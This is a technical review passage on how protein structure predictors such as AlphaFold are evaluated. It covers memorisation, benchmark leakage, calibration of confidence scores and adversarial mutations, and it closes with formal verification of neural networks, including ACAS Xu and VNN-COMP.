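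The same tendency can cause errors in proteins that may not switch. The human protein BCCIPα shares 80 percent of its sequence with BCCIPβ but has a completely different measured structure, and AlphaFold predicts BCCIPβ's structure for it. Lee and Porter report that AlphaFold 2 and 3 make a similar error with pro-interleukin-18, predicting that it looks like interleukin-18.

### Memory or physics

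Other researchers think AlphaFold has learned something about the energies that hold proteins together. Roney and Ovchinnikov, whose work Kovalevskiy and colleagues discuss, gave it candidate structures for a protein without any evolutionary information. AlphaFold's confidence ranked the candidates almost in order of their closeness to the true structure, with an average rank correlation of 0.925. This ranking was more accurate than that of the energy function in Rosetta, an established physics-based program. A system that could only recall stored structures would have trouble ranking many different candidates this well.

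Chakravarty and colleagues tested whether the same ranking method could identify the more stable fold of each fold switcher. It was correct half the time, no better than chance. The two results are compatible. AlphaFold may have learned an approximation to folding energies that works well for ordinary proteins but fails for proteins with two plausible folds.

The most direct test of memorisation is to train the network without the structures in question. Other researchers had already done this with CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 trained without the alternative shapes of proteins. According to Lee and Porter, CFold still found 57 percent of the missing shapes, so the network can go beyond its training data to some extent. But the shapes it found involved small or moderate changes, and it struggled with large ones.

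In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) ran CFold on eight fold-switching proteins. AlphaFold 2 can predict both folds of seven of them. CFold's training data contained the second fold of only one, and CFold found that one easily. In 1,300 to 4,300 attempts on each of the other seven proteins, it found the second fold with high confidence only once. It also gave some incorrect structures higher confidence than correct ones.

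CFold learned from about half as many structures as AlphaFold 2, so it might simply be a weaker predictor. Schafer and Porter reply that the same kind of network does nearly as well with 10,000 training structures as with 100,000, and CFold had more than 50,000. They accept that retraining AlphaFold 2 with only these few folds removed from its training data would be the decisive experiment, but it would take a lot of computing.

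Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, still argue that its successes come from evolutionary evidence. When they scrambled that evidence in 12 groups of sequences that had given correct folds, AlphaFold got fewer right. Lee and Porter answer that CFold, given the same 12 groups, produced no correct structure in 1,200 attempts. Both findings could be true if the evolutionary evidence is enough for AlphaFold to reproduce a memorised fold but not enough to determine a fold by itself. Porter co-wrote all three papers that argue for memorisation, so a test by another group would be valuable.

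### Drug molecules on familiar and unfamiliar proteins

A similar question about unfamiliar cases applies to co-folding models, which also place a small molecule in the protein. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding…*, were unusually well placed to test it. While looking for drugs that block Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, their laboratory had measured but not published the structures of 551 molecules bound to it. Of these structures, 489 were clear enough to use.

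The table sets their results beside the study of G protein-coupled receptors by Zhang and colleagues and AlphaFold 3's score on the PoseBusters benchmark.

| Test | Model | Allowed error | Correct poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoseBusters | AlphaFold 3 | 2 Å | 80.5% |
| Mac1 | AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 | 2 Å | about 70% each |
| Mac1 | Boltz-2 | 2 Å | 53% |
| Mac1 | DOCK3.7 (physics-based) | 2 Å | 40% |
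| Receptors from unseen families | Boltz-1x | 2.5 Å | 37% |

Mac1 was a familiar protein, though the molecules tested with it were unfamiliar. Up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier molecules were already in public databases when the developers collected their training data. The score was much lower for the receptors, which were unfamiliar proteins, but it came from a different model.

Within each study, however, similarity to the training data did not predict which cases would fail. AlphaFold 3 placed some Mac1 molecules within 1 ångström of their experimental positions, although its training data contained nothing like them. Boltz-1x predicted some very unfamiliar receptors correctly but failed on some familiar ones. A user therefore can't identify the likely failures just by looking up the nearest known structure.

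Changes in the protein's shape were a more consistent problem. In 20 of the Mac1 structures, a loop had moved by about 8 ångströms to make room for the molecule, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these movements. It correctly predicted 4 of 19 backbone twists, and also predicted eight that had not happened. These movements are rare in the Mac1 set, so they hardly affect the average score, and some may be side effects of the crystal. AlphaFold 3 often placed the molecule correctly even when it predicted the surrounding protein incorrectly, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that it relies more on learned patterns than on physics.

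Zhang and colleagues also showed how easily a benchmark's test cases can end up in a model's training data. Boltz-2 came out while they were working, and its training data included 73 of their 253 receptor structures. It scored better than Boltz-1x overall, but the gains were mostly on those 73. On the other 180, the difference between the two models was small enough to be due to chance.

Suppose a new model gets 90 percent of leaked cases right and 37 percent of the rest, exactly as its predecessor did. With 73 leaked cases out of 253, its score is

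$$\frac{73\times 0.90 + 180\times 0.37}{253} \approx 0.52$$

The benchmark score would rise from 37 to 52 percent, although the new model would be no better at predicting new structures. Unpublished structures, such as the Mac1 set and the CASP targets, avoid this problem only until someone publishes them.

### What a confidence score can miss

Rare failures would matter much less if AlphaFold's bad predictions always came with low confidence, because users could discard them. Its confidence score, pLDDT, is good on average. Terwilliger and colleagues report that in DeepMind's own tests, pLDDT was as likely to be too low as too high and had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy, measured by LDDT. CASP judges the accuracy estimates that predictors supply with their models to be "consistently reliable".

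A score is calibrated if, among all the cases with score $c$, the average true accuracy is also $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\text{true accuracy} \mid \text{score} = c\,] = c$$

This can hold while the score is badly wrong for a whole class of proteins. Take 10,000 residues with a pLDDT of 90. Suppose 9,800 of them belong to ordinary proteins and have a true LDDT of 91, while 200 belong to fold switchers and have a true LDDT of 41. The average is

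$$\frac{9{,}800\times 91 + 200\times 41}{10{,}000} = 90$$

so the score is perfectly calibrated, yet it is 49 points too high for every residue in the small class. Someone who studies only fold switchers would find it useless.

A correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a small class of residues that have large errors. The score accounts for 58 percent ($0.76^2$) of the variance in true accuracy. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points, its variance is 225, and the unexplained 42 percent is about 95. A class that makes up 2 percent of all residues and is off by 49 points adds $0.02\times 49^2$, or 48, which is only about half of the unexplained variance.

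Verburgt, Zhang and Kihara (2025) found in *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* that the prediction for human guanylate-binding protein 2 in AlphaFold's public database contains an incorrect helix and loop in the middle of the protein. AlphaFold's confidence score (pLDDT) for that region is between 81 and 91, a range that users normally trust.

Across 530 proteins, the average error in pLDDT was only about 5 points. But among the residues AlphaFold predicted very badly, with a true LDDT below 50, 14.3 percent had a pLDDT above 90. Verburgt and colleagues replaced the part of the network that computes the score. Their version also measures how much the predicted structure varies when parts of the network are switched off at random, and it cut the share of these severe errors to 7.6 percent. It gave a useful warning about the wrongly predicted region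 of guanylate-binding protein 2, scoring it 49 to 76. But it gave scores of 72 to 97 to a flexible tail in another protein that both versions had wrongly predicted as a helix.

Similar false helices may be common. Sarti and Cazals built a separate score based on how tightly a predicted structure is packed and applied it to 23,393 predictions for human proteins. In 15.8 percent of them, at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but looked implausible by the packing score, mostly in long, bent helices. Three standard programs for checking structures did not single out these regions. These disagreements between the two scores are not confirmed errors, because nobody has measured the structures of most of these proteins.

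Recalibration can fix a score that is too high or too low overall. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) used isotonic calibration to do this for predictions of how two proteins fit together. The method replaces each raw score with the share of correct predictions seen at about that score, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability. The resulting probabilities are well calibrated. But the method doesn't reorder the scores, so a wrong prediction that scored above a right one can never end up below it.

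A confidence score may also work well for one task and badly for another. For Mac1, AlphaFold 3's confidence is higher for a randomly chosen correct pose than for a randomly chosen incorrect one 76 percent of the time. For three other proteins, Kim and colleagues then used the same score to separate molecules that bind from molecules that do not. The score ranked a binding molecule above a non-binding one 46, 56 and 61 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The older docking program's figures were 71 to 79 percent, though it had an advantage because it had originally been used to select the molecules.

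### When a warning score is enough

Suppose users accept a prediction only if its confidence $c(x)$ is at least some threshold $t$. The worst case that still concerns them is

$$W_t(f) = \min_{x \in S,\; c(x)\ge t} s(f,x)$$

Raising the threshold helps only if it removes the worst failures along with the mediocre ones. A single confident failure in $S$ makes $W_t$ at least as bad as that failure, and the prediction for guanylate-binding protein 2 is one such failure at thresholds people use.

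A confidence threshold can still select predictions that are more accurate on average. Zhang and colleagues' study used a related confidence score called ipTM, which rates how the molecule and protein fit together. When ipTM was above 0.95, the pose was right in more than 75 percent of cases, twice the overall rate. Some molecules bind to a secondary site on the receptor, and Boltz often put them in the main pocket instead, but ipTM was below 0.80 every time this happened. Rejecting predictions with scores below 0.80 would have avoided every known error of that kind in this set, though a different family of receptors might not behave the same way.

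Disagreement between two models may also warn of an error, but this works best if the models make different mistakes. On Mac1, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 mostly went wrong on the same molecules, with a correlation of 0.72 between their errors. The correlation between the errors of AlphaFold 3 and the physics-based docking program was only 0.45. Every method failed on one flexible molecule, and both AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 gave their wrong answers high confidence.

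Crystallographers can risk trusting confident predictions because they can detect serious errors using their own data. A badly wrong model usually fails to produce a readable map, so they lose one attempt and perhaps have to run another experiment. A chemist who designs molecules around a wrong pocket gets no such signal and may spend months making compounds before discovering the mistake. Physics-based calculations can provide an earlier check. Zhang and colleagues used them on 84 receptor cases in which Boltz had found the right pocket but the wrong pose, and recovered a correct pose among the top five candidates in 45.

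## Protein structure predictors tested with altered inputs

Researchers can test a structure predictor without a new experiment by changing the input for a protein that laboratories have already measured and running the predictor again. They choose changes whose effects should be obvious from physics. If a change destroys the pocket where a molecule binds, the predictor should no longer place the molecule there, and if a change is harmless, the prediction should stay the same.

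Let $x$ be the original input and $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the prediction, $g$ the true structure and $d$ some distance between structures. The test compares

$$d\big(f(x),f(x')\big) \quad\text{with}\quad d\big(g(x),g(x')\big)$$

A predictor is too rigid if the first distance is much smaller than the second, and too sensitive if it is much larger. Testers rarely know $g(x')$, so they have to estimate it using physical arguments.

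### ATP in a ruined pocket

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) ran this test on four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Its main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a tail of three negatively charged phosphate groups, and positively charged side chains in CDK2's binding pocket hold the tail in place.

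The researchers picked the 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 ångströms of ATP and replaced all of them at once, in three different ways. Replacing them with glycine, which has almost no side chain, removed the contacts. Replacing them with phenylalanine filled the space with bulky, oily rings. In the third version they reversed the chemistry by giving each residue a very dissimilar partner, chosen by the Miyata distance:

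$$m(a,b)^2=\frac{(p_a-p_b)^2}{\sigma_p^2}+\frac{(v_a-v_b)^2}{\sigma_v^2}$$

Here $m(a,b)$ is the distance between amino acids $a$ and $b$, $p$ is polarity, $v$ is volume, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation that puts polarity and volume on the same scale. Lysine, a large, positively charged amino acid, was replaced with tiny glycine, and aspartate, a small, negatively charged one, was replaced with tryptophan, the bulkiest amino acid.

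To check their expectations, Masters and colleagues also simulated the atoms' motion using standard equations for the forces between them. The simulation helps ATP move in and out of the pocket many times, and the share of time it spends inside indicates whether binding is favourable.

| Pocket | ATP bound in simulation | Where the models placed ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 61% | In the right place, from 0.2 Å off (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å off (RoseTTAFold) |
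| Contacts removed | 42% | All four kept it in the same position, with small shifts |
| Space filled | 0% | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 kept it fully inside; the other two moved it but kept it near the pocket |
| Chemistry reversed | 0% | All four kept it in the pocket, in much the same position |

RoseTTAFold's prediction even moved slightly closer to the natural position when the contacts disappeared, from 2.2 to 2.0 ångströms away. In the filled and reversed pockets, several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The models did respond a little to the changes, and Boltz-1 and Chai-1, for example, stacked part of the ATP against one of the new tryptophans.

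The first alteration is weaker evidence than the other two. In the simulation, ATP still spent 42 percent of its time in the pocket without side chains, because it could touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocked its way in. A predictor that leaves ATP there is therefore not clearly wrong. The simulation is also only a rough guide, since ATP spent just 61 percent of its time in the natural pocket.

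CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1 bound to a drug-like molecule, which was not in the training data. Three of the models kept the molecule close to its natural position after every alteration, and RoseTTAFold failed even on the unaltered protein. But MEK1 belongs to the same broad family of enzymes as CDK2 and also has an ATP pocket, so it was only partly unfamiliar.

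The researchers then altered the pockets of 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on each. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position in 78 percent of the natural complexes and 42 to 52 percent of the altered ones. If every pose that was correct after the alterations had also been correct before, between a third and nearly half of the correct poses changed. AlphaFold 3 did respond to the alterations, but too little given how drastic they were.

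The models' confidence was of little use for predicting failures, because the share of molecules that stayed in place was about the same at every confidence level. In *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, a review of protein design, Lu and Huang (2026) note that reversing the chemistry around ATP did not substantially reduce the models' confidence either. Masters and colleagues also could not find any property of the protein or the molecule that predicted which complexes would fail.

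They suggest that the models' inputs are the cause. Most co-folding models rely heavily on related sequences from other organisms. When 11 residues change in a protein of a few hundred, a database search probably returns the same relatives as before, and those relatives still have intact pockets, so most of the network's input is unchanged.

Relying on the familiar pocket works well for real drug molecules. In the Mac1 experiments, Kim and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 put 94 percent of the molecules in the right part of the protein, compared with 83 percent for a physics-based docking program. A benchmark of real complexes can't show whether a model has learned why molecules bind or only where they usually bind, because it contains almost no disrupted pockets.

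### Replacing 40 percent of a protein

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, altered whole proteins instead of pockets. They used 200 proteins published after AlphaFold 3's training data ended, half of them single chains and half complexes of several chains. They replaced 5, 10, 20, 40 and then 70 percent of each protein's residues, keeping the earlier replacements each time. In a separate test, they deleted 1 to 10 percent of the residues.

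The researchers chose the replacements to do as much damage as possible, such as a large, water-loving residue in place of a small, oily one. Residues near the middle of the sequence were up to ten times as likely to be replaced as those at the ends, since the middle more often lies in the protein's core. Targeting buried residues directly gave nearly the same results.

The researchers used the TM-score to compare each new prediction with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the unaltered protein. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 usually means that two structures have the same overall fold. With 40 percent of the residues replaced, single chains kept their predicted fold on average, as did more than 40 percent of the complexes. Most single chains also kept it after losing 10 percent of their residues. The predictions collapsed only at 70 percent replacement.

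The contacts between chains were much less stable. After 20 percent replacement, about half of them no longer matched the original prediction.

AlphaFold 3's ranking score, which measures its confidence in a whole structure, fell slowly as more residues were replaced. It averaged 0.73 with 5 percent replaced and 0.62 with 20 percent replaced, still above the 0.6 that users commonly treat as high confidence, and dropped below that level only at 40 percent. Deletions lowered the score more sharply, from 0.76 with 1 percent of residues missing to 0.48 with 10 percent missing.

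When Feldman and colleagues first replaced residues, they left the related sequences unchanged, which could have kept the predicted structures from changing. They therefore searched for related sequences again using the altered proteins. The predicted structures then changed slightly less in response to the replacements.

ESMFold, a predictor built on a protein language model, works from a single sequence without using related ones. Its predictions changed much sooner, with most single-chain predictions losing their original fold between 20 and 40 percent replacement. For one protein with 40 percent of its residues replaced, AlphaFold 3's new structure had a TM-score of 0.75 against its original, compared with 0.29 for ESMFold's. ESMFold is less accurate on ordinary proteins, and nobody knows whether its predictions for the altered sequences are any closer to the real structures. But the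 contrast fits the idea that related sequences keep AlphaFold's predictions from changing.

### When five residues change everything

Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues reported the opposite problem in *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023). They changed at most five residues in each of 111 proteins linked to Covid-19, and AlphaFold 2 often predicted a very different structure.

They wanted changes that ought to be harmless, so they limited them using BLOSUM62, a table that scores how often one amino acid replaces another in related natural proteins. If $B_{ab}$ is the score for replacing $a$ with $b$, the distance between a sequence $s$ and an altered one $s'$ is

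$$D(s,s')=\sum_i \left(B_{s_i s_i}-B_{s_i s'_i}\right)$$

Replacing isoleucine with the very similar valine adds 1 to the distance, while replacing tryptophan with glycine adds 13. The limit was 20, an average of 4 for each of five changes, so one or two of the changes could be drastic, but not all five.

For each protein, the researchers drew 20 altered sequences at random within these limits and kept the one whose predicted structure moved furthest. They also proved that finding such changes is NP-complete for structure-predicting networks in general, so probably no efficient method always works. Twenty draws are a tiny sample, since a protein of 300 residues has about $5\times10^{16}$ ways to change exactly five of them, before the similarity limit removes some.

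The chosen sequences moved the predicted structures by an average of about 15 ångströms (RMSD). The mean Global Distance Test score, which averages the shares of residues that stay within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their original positions, was only about 35 percent. Alkhouri and colleagues argue that such large shifts must be errors, because natural proteins that share half their residues typically differ by only about 1 ångström.

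The average covers shifts ranging from about 1 ångström to more than 50. One protein of 165 residues moved by 1.0 ångström, and AlphaFold's average confidence in its original structure was 98. Another, with 540 residues, moved by 49.5 ångströms, but its original confidence was only 55. The average across its 20 draws was 37.8 ångströms, so almost any change moved it. AlphaFold's original prediction for that protein was uncertain, so the shift may have little to do with the five residues. Alkhouri and colleagues do not compare these shifts with the variation between repeated runs on an unchanged sequence, which would have settled whether the altered residues caused them.

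Low confidence doesn't explain every case. The predicted structure of one 2,511-residue protein changed by an RMSD of 33.8 ångströms despite an average confidence of 86. But proteins that long usually have several domains, and turning one domain by 20 degrees moves atoms 100 ångströms from the hinge by about 35 ångströms, so the RMSD could be large even if every domain kept its shape.

In *AF2-Mutation*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by switching off the random elements in AlphaFold 2 and scoring structures by LDDT, a local measure that barely changes when a whole domain rotates. They allowed only three changes per protein but searched for them more cleverly. Their program started with 32 sets of changes, combined them to make new ones, kept whichever did more damage, and repeated this four times.

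Replacing three residues lowered the LDDT by an average of 4.4 points out of 100. When the program could also insert and delete residues, the average drop was 10.8 points and the largest was 46.6. The program beat a random search that had the same number of tries. So AlphaFold 2 has serious weak spots, but the typical damage is far milder than the 15-ångström figure from the other attack suggests.

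Part of the apparent damage also came from how Yuan and colleagues updated the set of related sequences during the attack. A fresh search is slow, so they only edited the old set to fit each altered protein. With the edited set, replacements appeared to lower the LDDT by 8.7 points, and the mixed changes by 33.3. When they ran a fresh search, half to two thirds of the apparent drop disappeared.

A large change in a prediction may be informative. SPNS2, a protein that carries molecules through cell membranes, alternates between a shape open to the inside of the cell and one open to the outside. AlphaFold 2 predicted the inward-open shape for the original sequence and the outward-open shape after three amino acids were replaced. At least one of those replacements may break a bond that holds the inward-open shape together.

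### Too rigid and too sensitive at once

A predictor can respond too little to some input changes and too much to others. A staircase drawn over a smooth slope has the same average steepness as the slope, but it is flat along each step, where the slope rises, and jumps at each edge, where the slope barely changes. Feldman and colleagues suggest that structure predictors may behave similarly, predicting the same structure until the accumulated changes are large enough to switch the prediction to another.

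The findings on AlphaFold do not quite prove that one model has both faults. The 2023 attacks used AlphaFold 2 and kept the worst result of many tries, while the 2026 study tested AlphaFold 3 with one set of replacements at each level. They also used different proteins and measures.

Better evidence comes from Chai-1 in the study by Masters and colleagues, who also altered a molecule instead of a protein. They added methyl groups one at a time to glucose in the pocket of an enzyme. Each methyl group takes up space and removes a hydrogen bond that helps hold the glucose. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first addition. Masters and colleagues treat this as the expected response, but in their own simulation glucose was still bound 81 percent of the time with one methyl group and 6 percent with two. Chai-1 therefore moved the glucose out too early, yet it left ATP inside a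 pocket packed with phenylalanine, where the simulation found no binding.

Boltz-1 kept glucose close to the pocket even when every position was blocked. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative tail with groups carrying up to three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the molecule part of the way out, while RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 hardly moved it. No model was consistently the most responsive.

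### How anyone knows that the answer is wrong

Nobody has measured the structure of CDK2 with 11 phenylalanines in its pocket, or of the 200 proteins with 40 percent of their residues replaced. Both groups call the predictions wrong based on an argument about how such proteins would behave. Feldman and colleagues accept that some proteins might tolerate the milder changes.

The argument is stronger for some changes than for others. Natural proteins that share only 40 percent of their residues often have similar structures, so a preserved fold is not suspicious in itself. Feldman and colleagues reply that evolution has removed the harmful changes from those proteins, whereas they deliberately chose harmful ones. Their reply is convincing for the 200 predictions as a group, but it can't be used to tell which of them are wrong, or by how much.

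Many of the altered proteins probably would not fold at all, but AlphaFold always outputs a structure, and a co-folding model always places the molecule somewhere. Only the confidence score can show that there is no good answer, so a high score on a ruined protein is stronger evidence against the model than an unchanged structure. Judged by its confidence scores, AlphaFold 3 did badly at 20 percent replacement and somewhat better at 40 percent.

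Game engines are easier to judge than protein structure predictors, because the rules of chess can be used to find contradictory evaluations and a successful attack on KataGo makes it lose the game. The closest equivalent for proteins is a prediction with overlapping atoms, which is wrong regardless of the true structure.

### A check against measured mutants

In *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026) compiled X-ray structures for 6,967 pairs, each made up of a natural protein and a mutant with one residue changed. Each natural protein had at least five separate structures, so the researchers could distinguish the effect of a mutation from the ordinary variation between crystals.

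For residue $i$ in two structures $p$ and $q$, they measured how much the distances to its $N$ neighbours differ:

$$D_i(p,q)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(r_{ij}^{\,p}-r_{ij}^{\,q}\right)^2}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the distance between residues $i$ and $j$. They then divided the average difference between mutant and natural structures by the average difference between natural structures of the same protein. A ratio of 1 means that the mutation changed nothing beyond ordinary variation. The measured ratio averaged about 2 at the changed residue and fell almost to 1 beyond 12 to 15 ångströms.

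Across all the mutants, the changes AlphaFold 3 predicted at the altered residue correlated with the measured changes at about 0.55. For mutations whose effect was more than five standard deviations above ordinary variation, the correlation fell to about 0.2. On a logarithmic scale, the predictions therefore account for about 30 percent of the variation overall and 4 percent for the strongest mutations.

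Correlations often shrink when only extreme cases are compared, because those cases differ less from one another. Liu and colleagues answer this objection with two findings: AlphaFold 3's errors were also larger for strong mutations, and a simple physical quantity, the change in water-exposed surface area around the mutation, kept a correlation of about 0.6 with the measured changes regardless of mutation strength. That quantity cannot be used for prediction, because calculating it requires the mutant's structure, but it shows that strong mutations follow a pattern that AlphaFold 3 misses.

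Keeping only predictions with a pLDDT of at least 90 did not help, and Boltz-2 did about as badly. Results were even worse for 181 mutants whose exact sequences were not in AlphaFold 3's training data.

This check supports the claim that AlphaFold 3 is rigid. It tends to predict something close to the natural structure even when a mutation has changed that structure, and it does so even when its confidence is high. The measured mutants can't confirm the more extreme claims, because each has only one replacement, usually on the protein's surface, and all of them folded well enough to form crystals. The data therefore include no proteins with ruined cores.

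There is less evidence that the predictors are too sensitive. The measured effects are mostly local, which supports the assumption that a few mild changes seldom rearrange a whole protein. But when Liu and colleagues tested a later version of AlphaFold, its predictions typically erred by changing too little.

### Predictors as judges of new proteins

AlphaFold was not designed to predict the effects of small changes to a sequence. Liu and colleagues explain that its training rewards reproducing one measured structure for each sequence, not predicting how the structures of two nearly identical sequences differ. The training data also consist almost entirely of stable natural proteins, so they include very few examples of mutations that ruin a structure. These limitations matter little for predicting the structure of an ordinary protein.

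Protein designers use structure predictors to judge altered sequences. Programs such as BindCraft try to create proteins that bind to a chosen target, for instance to block a virus. They change the sequence step by step, use AlphaFold to find changes that improve the predicted result, and discard designs whose predicted structures have low confidence scores.

Feldman and colleagues warn that if the predicted structure doesn't respond to changes in the sequence, these steps have no useful information to guide them. That is probably too strong for binding proteins, because the contacts between chains did respond to replacements in their tests. Design programs have also had successes. For example, Lu and Huang describe a new protein that binds the cancer drug exatecan, which its designers made by alternating between AlphaFold 3 and a program that proposes sequences.

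Lu and Huang discuss an analysis of 3,766 laboratory-tested designed proteins, in which a large share of those above a recommended AlphaFold 3 score still did not bind. One reason is that the models learned from complexes that exist, so their confidence scores estimate whether a pose is right assuming the two molecules bind.

Rarity makes this worse. Suppose that one design in ten binds, and that a filter accepts 80 percent of the binders and 20 percent of the rest. The share of accepted designs that bind is then

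$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2}\approx 0.31$$

so more than two thirds of the accepted designs fail, even though the filter is right 80 percent of the time.

A design program that tries thousands of sequences and keeps those the predictor scores highest favours good designs, but also sequences that the predictor overrates. This search resembles an attacker's training against a frozen copy of KataGo, although the designer wants the predictor to be right. The predictor's accuracy on natural proteins is weak evidence of its accuracy on sequences selected this way.

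Designers can reduce the risk by adding a tool with different weaknesses. Feldman and colleagues recommend running ESMFold alongside AlphaFold 3, and adding programs trained on laboratory measurements of how changing a few residues affects a protein's stability. In the analysis of tested designs, physics-based measures helped separate binders from non-binders better than the predictors' own scores could alone.

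## Proofs about neural networks and explanations of how they work

Every test so far ran a system on some inputs and left the rest unexamined. Formal verification tries to cover all of them at once. A verifier takes a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and tries to prove that

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \in Y$$

A verification attempt ends with a proof that every input in $X$ gives an output in $Y$, with a counterexample, or with neither if time runs out. A proof covers the worst case over $X$, no matter who chooses the inputs, and requires no assumptions about the input distribution. But it doesn't cover inputs outside $X$, and its usefulness depends on how well $Y$ was chosen.

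### Two neurons by hand

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their verifier using a network with one input and two hidden neurons. A small variation on it shows how such proofs work. Let the input be $x$, and let

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as ReLU, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose $x$ can be anything from −1 to 2, and we want to prove that the output $y$ never exceeds 2.5. Interval arithmetic pushes the range of the input through the network one step at a time:

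- $x$ lies in $[-1,2]$, so $h_1$ lies in $[0,2]$.
- $-x$ lies in $[-2,1]$, so $h_2$ lies in $[0,1]$.
- Adding the two ranges puts $y$ in $[0,3]$.

The bound of 3 is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows both neurons to reach their maximum at the same input, which is impossible, because $h_1=2$ only when $x=2$ and $h_2=1$ only when $x=-1$.

Splitting the input at zero solves the problem. For $x$ in $[-1,0]$, $h_1$ is zero and $y$ lies in $[0,1]$. For $x$ in $[0,2]$, $h_2$ is zero and $y$ lies in $[0,2]$. So $y$ never exceeds 2, which proves the property.

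Another way is to bound each neuron by a straight line that still depends on $x$. For $x$ between −1 and 2, $h_1$ is at most $\tfrac{2}{3}(x+1)$ and $h_2$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{3}(2-x)$. Their sum is at most $\tfrac{1}{3}(x+4)$, which is at most 2, so the lines give the exact answer without a split. In larger networks the lines also lose precision at every layer, and the best current verifiers combine them with splitting.

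### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU neuron either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes which of the two each neuron does, the rest is easy linear algebra, but $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ combinations, which is about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network could be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". A network can represent such a list, using 1 for true and 0 for false. The example condition fails only when $a=0$, $b=0$ and $c=1$, and the neuron $\max(0,\,c-a-b)$ equals 1 in that case and 0 in every other. The sum of one such neuron per condition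 is the number of conditions that fail, so proving that the sum is never zero proves that no choice of values satisfies the whole list.

The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1 for this to work, because setting every variable to one half would also make the count zero. Extra neurons can detect and exclude values in between.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, and real ones may be easier to verify. In experiments by Katz and colleagues, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

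### What Katz and colleagues proved about ACAS Xu

Their test case was ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance software. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

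Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still fail in a case that wasn't simulated. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties and checked each on between one and 45 of the networks, 171 combinations in all. They proved that the property held in 130 combinations, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. For one property, they proved that all 42 networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" in a stated range of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Checking another property on 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing.

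Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the property that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. On reflection, the researchers found this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also shown.

These proofs are about the advice and do not show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision. The verifier also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result.

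### Sizes and properties in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual contest between verifiers. Each ACAS Xu problem now has a time limit of 116 seconds, although some originally took days. The table shows some of the problems.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Property to prove |
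|---|---|---|
| Control of simple machines | 1,000–4,000 | The machine stays safe from every state in a region |
| Filtering of sentences for a chatbot | 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a box around rephrasings of a sentence |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice is suitable throughout a region |
| Image recognition with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
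| Settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Violations of physical limits stay within a tolerance |
| Database and video-streaming decisions | 33,000–37 million | Errors stay bounded, or a larger input gives a larger output |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to some or all pixels |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others, so it settled 94 percent of the 3,373 problems in the main track. That figure depends on which problems people submitted. The largest network accounted for only 18 of the problems, and the transformer problems used unusually shallow and narrow networks so that verifiers could handle them.

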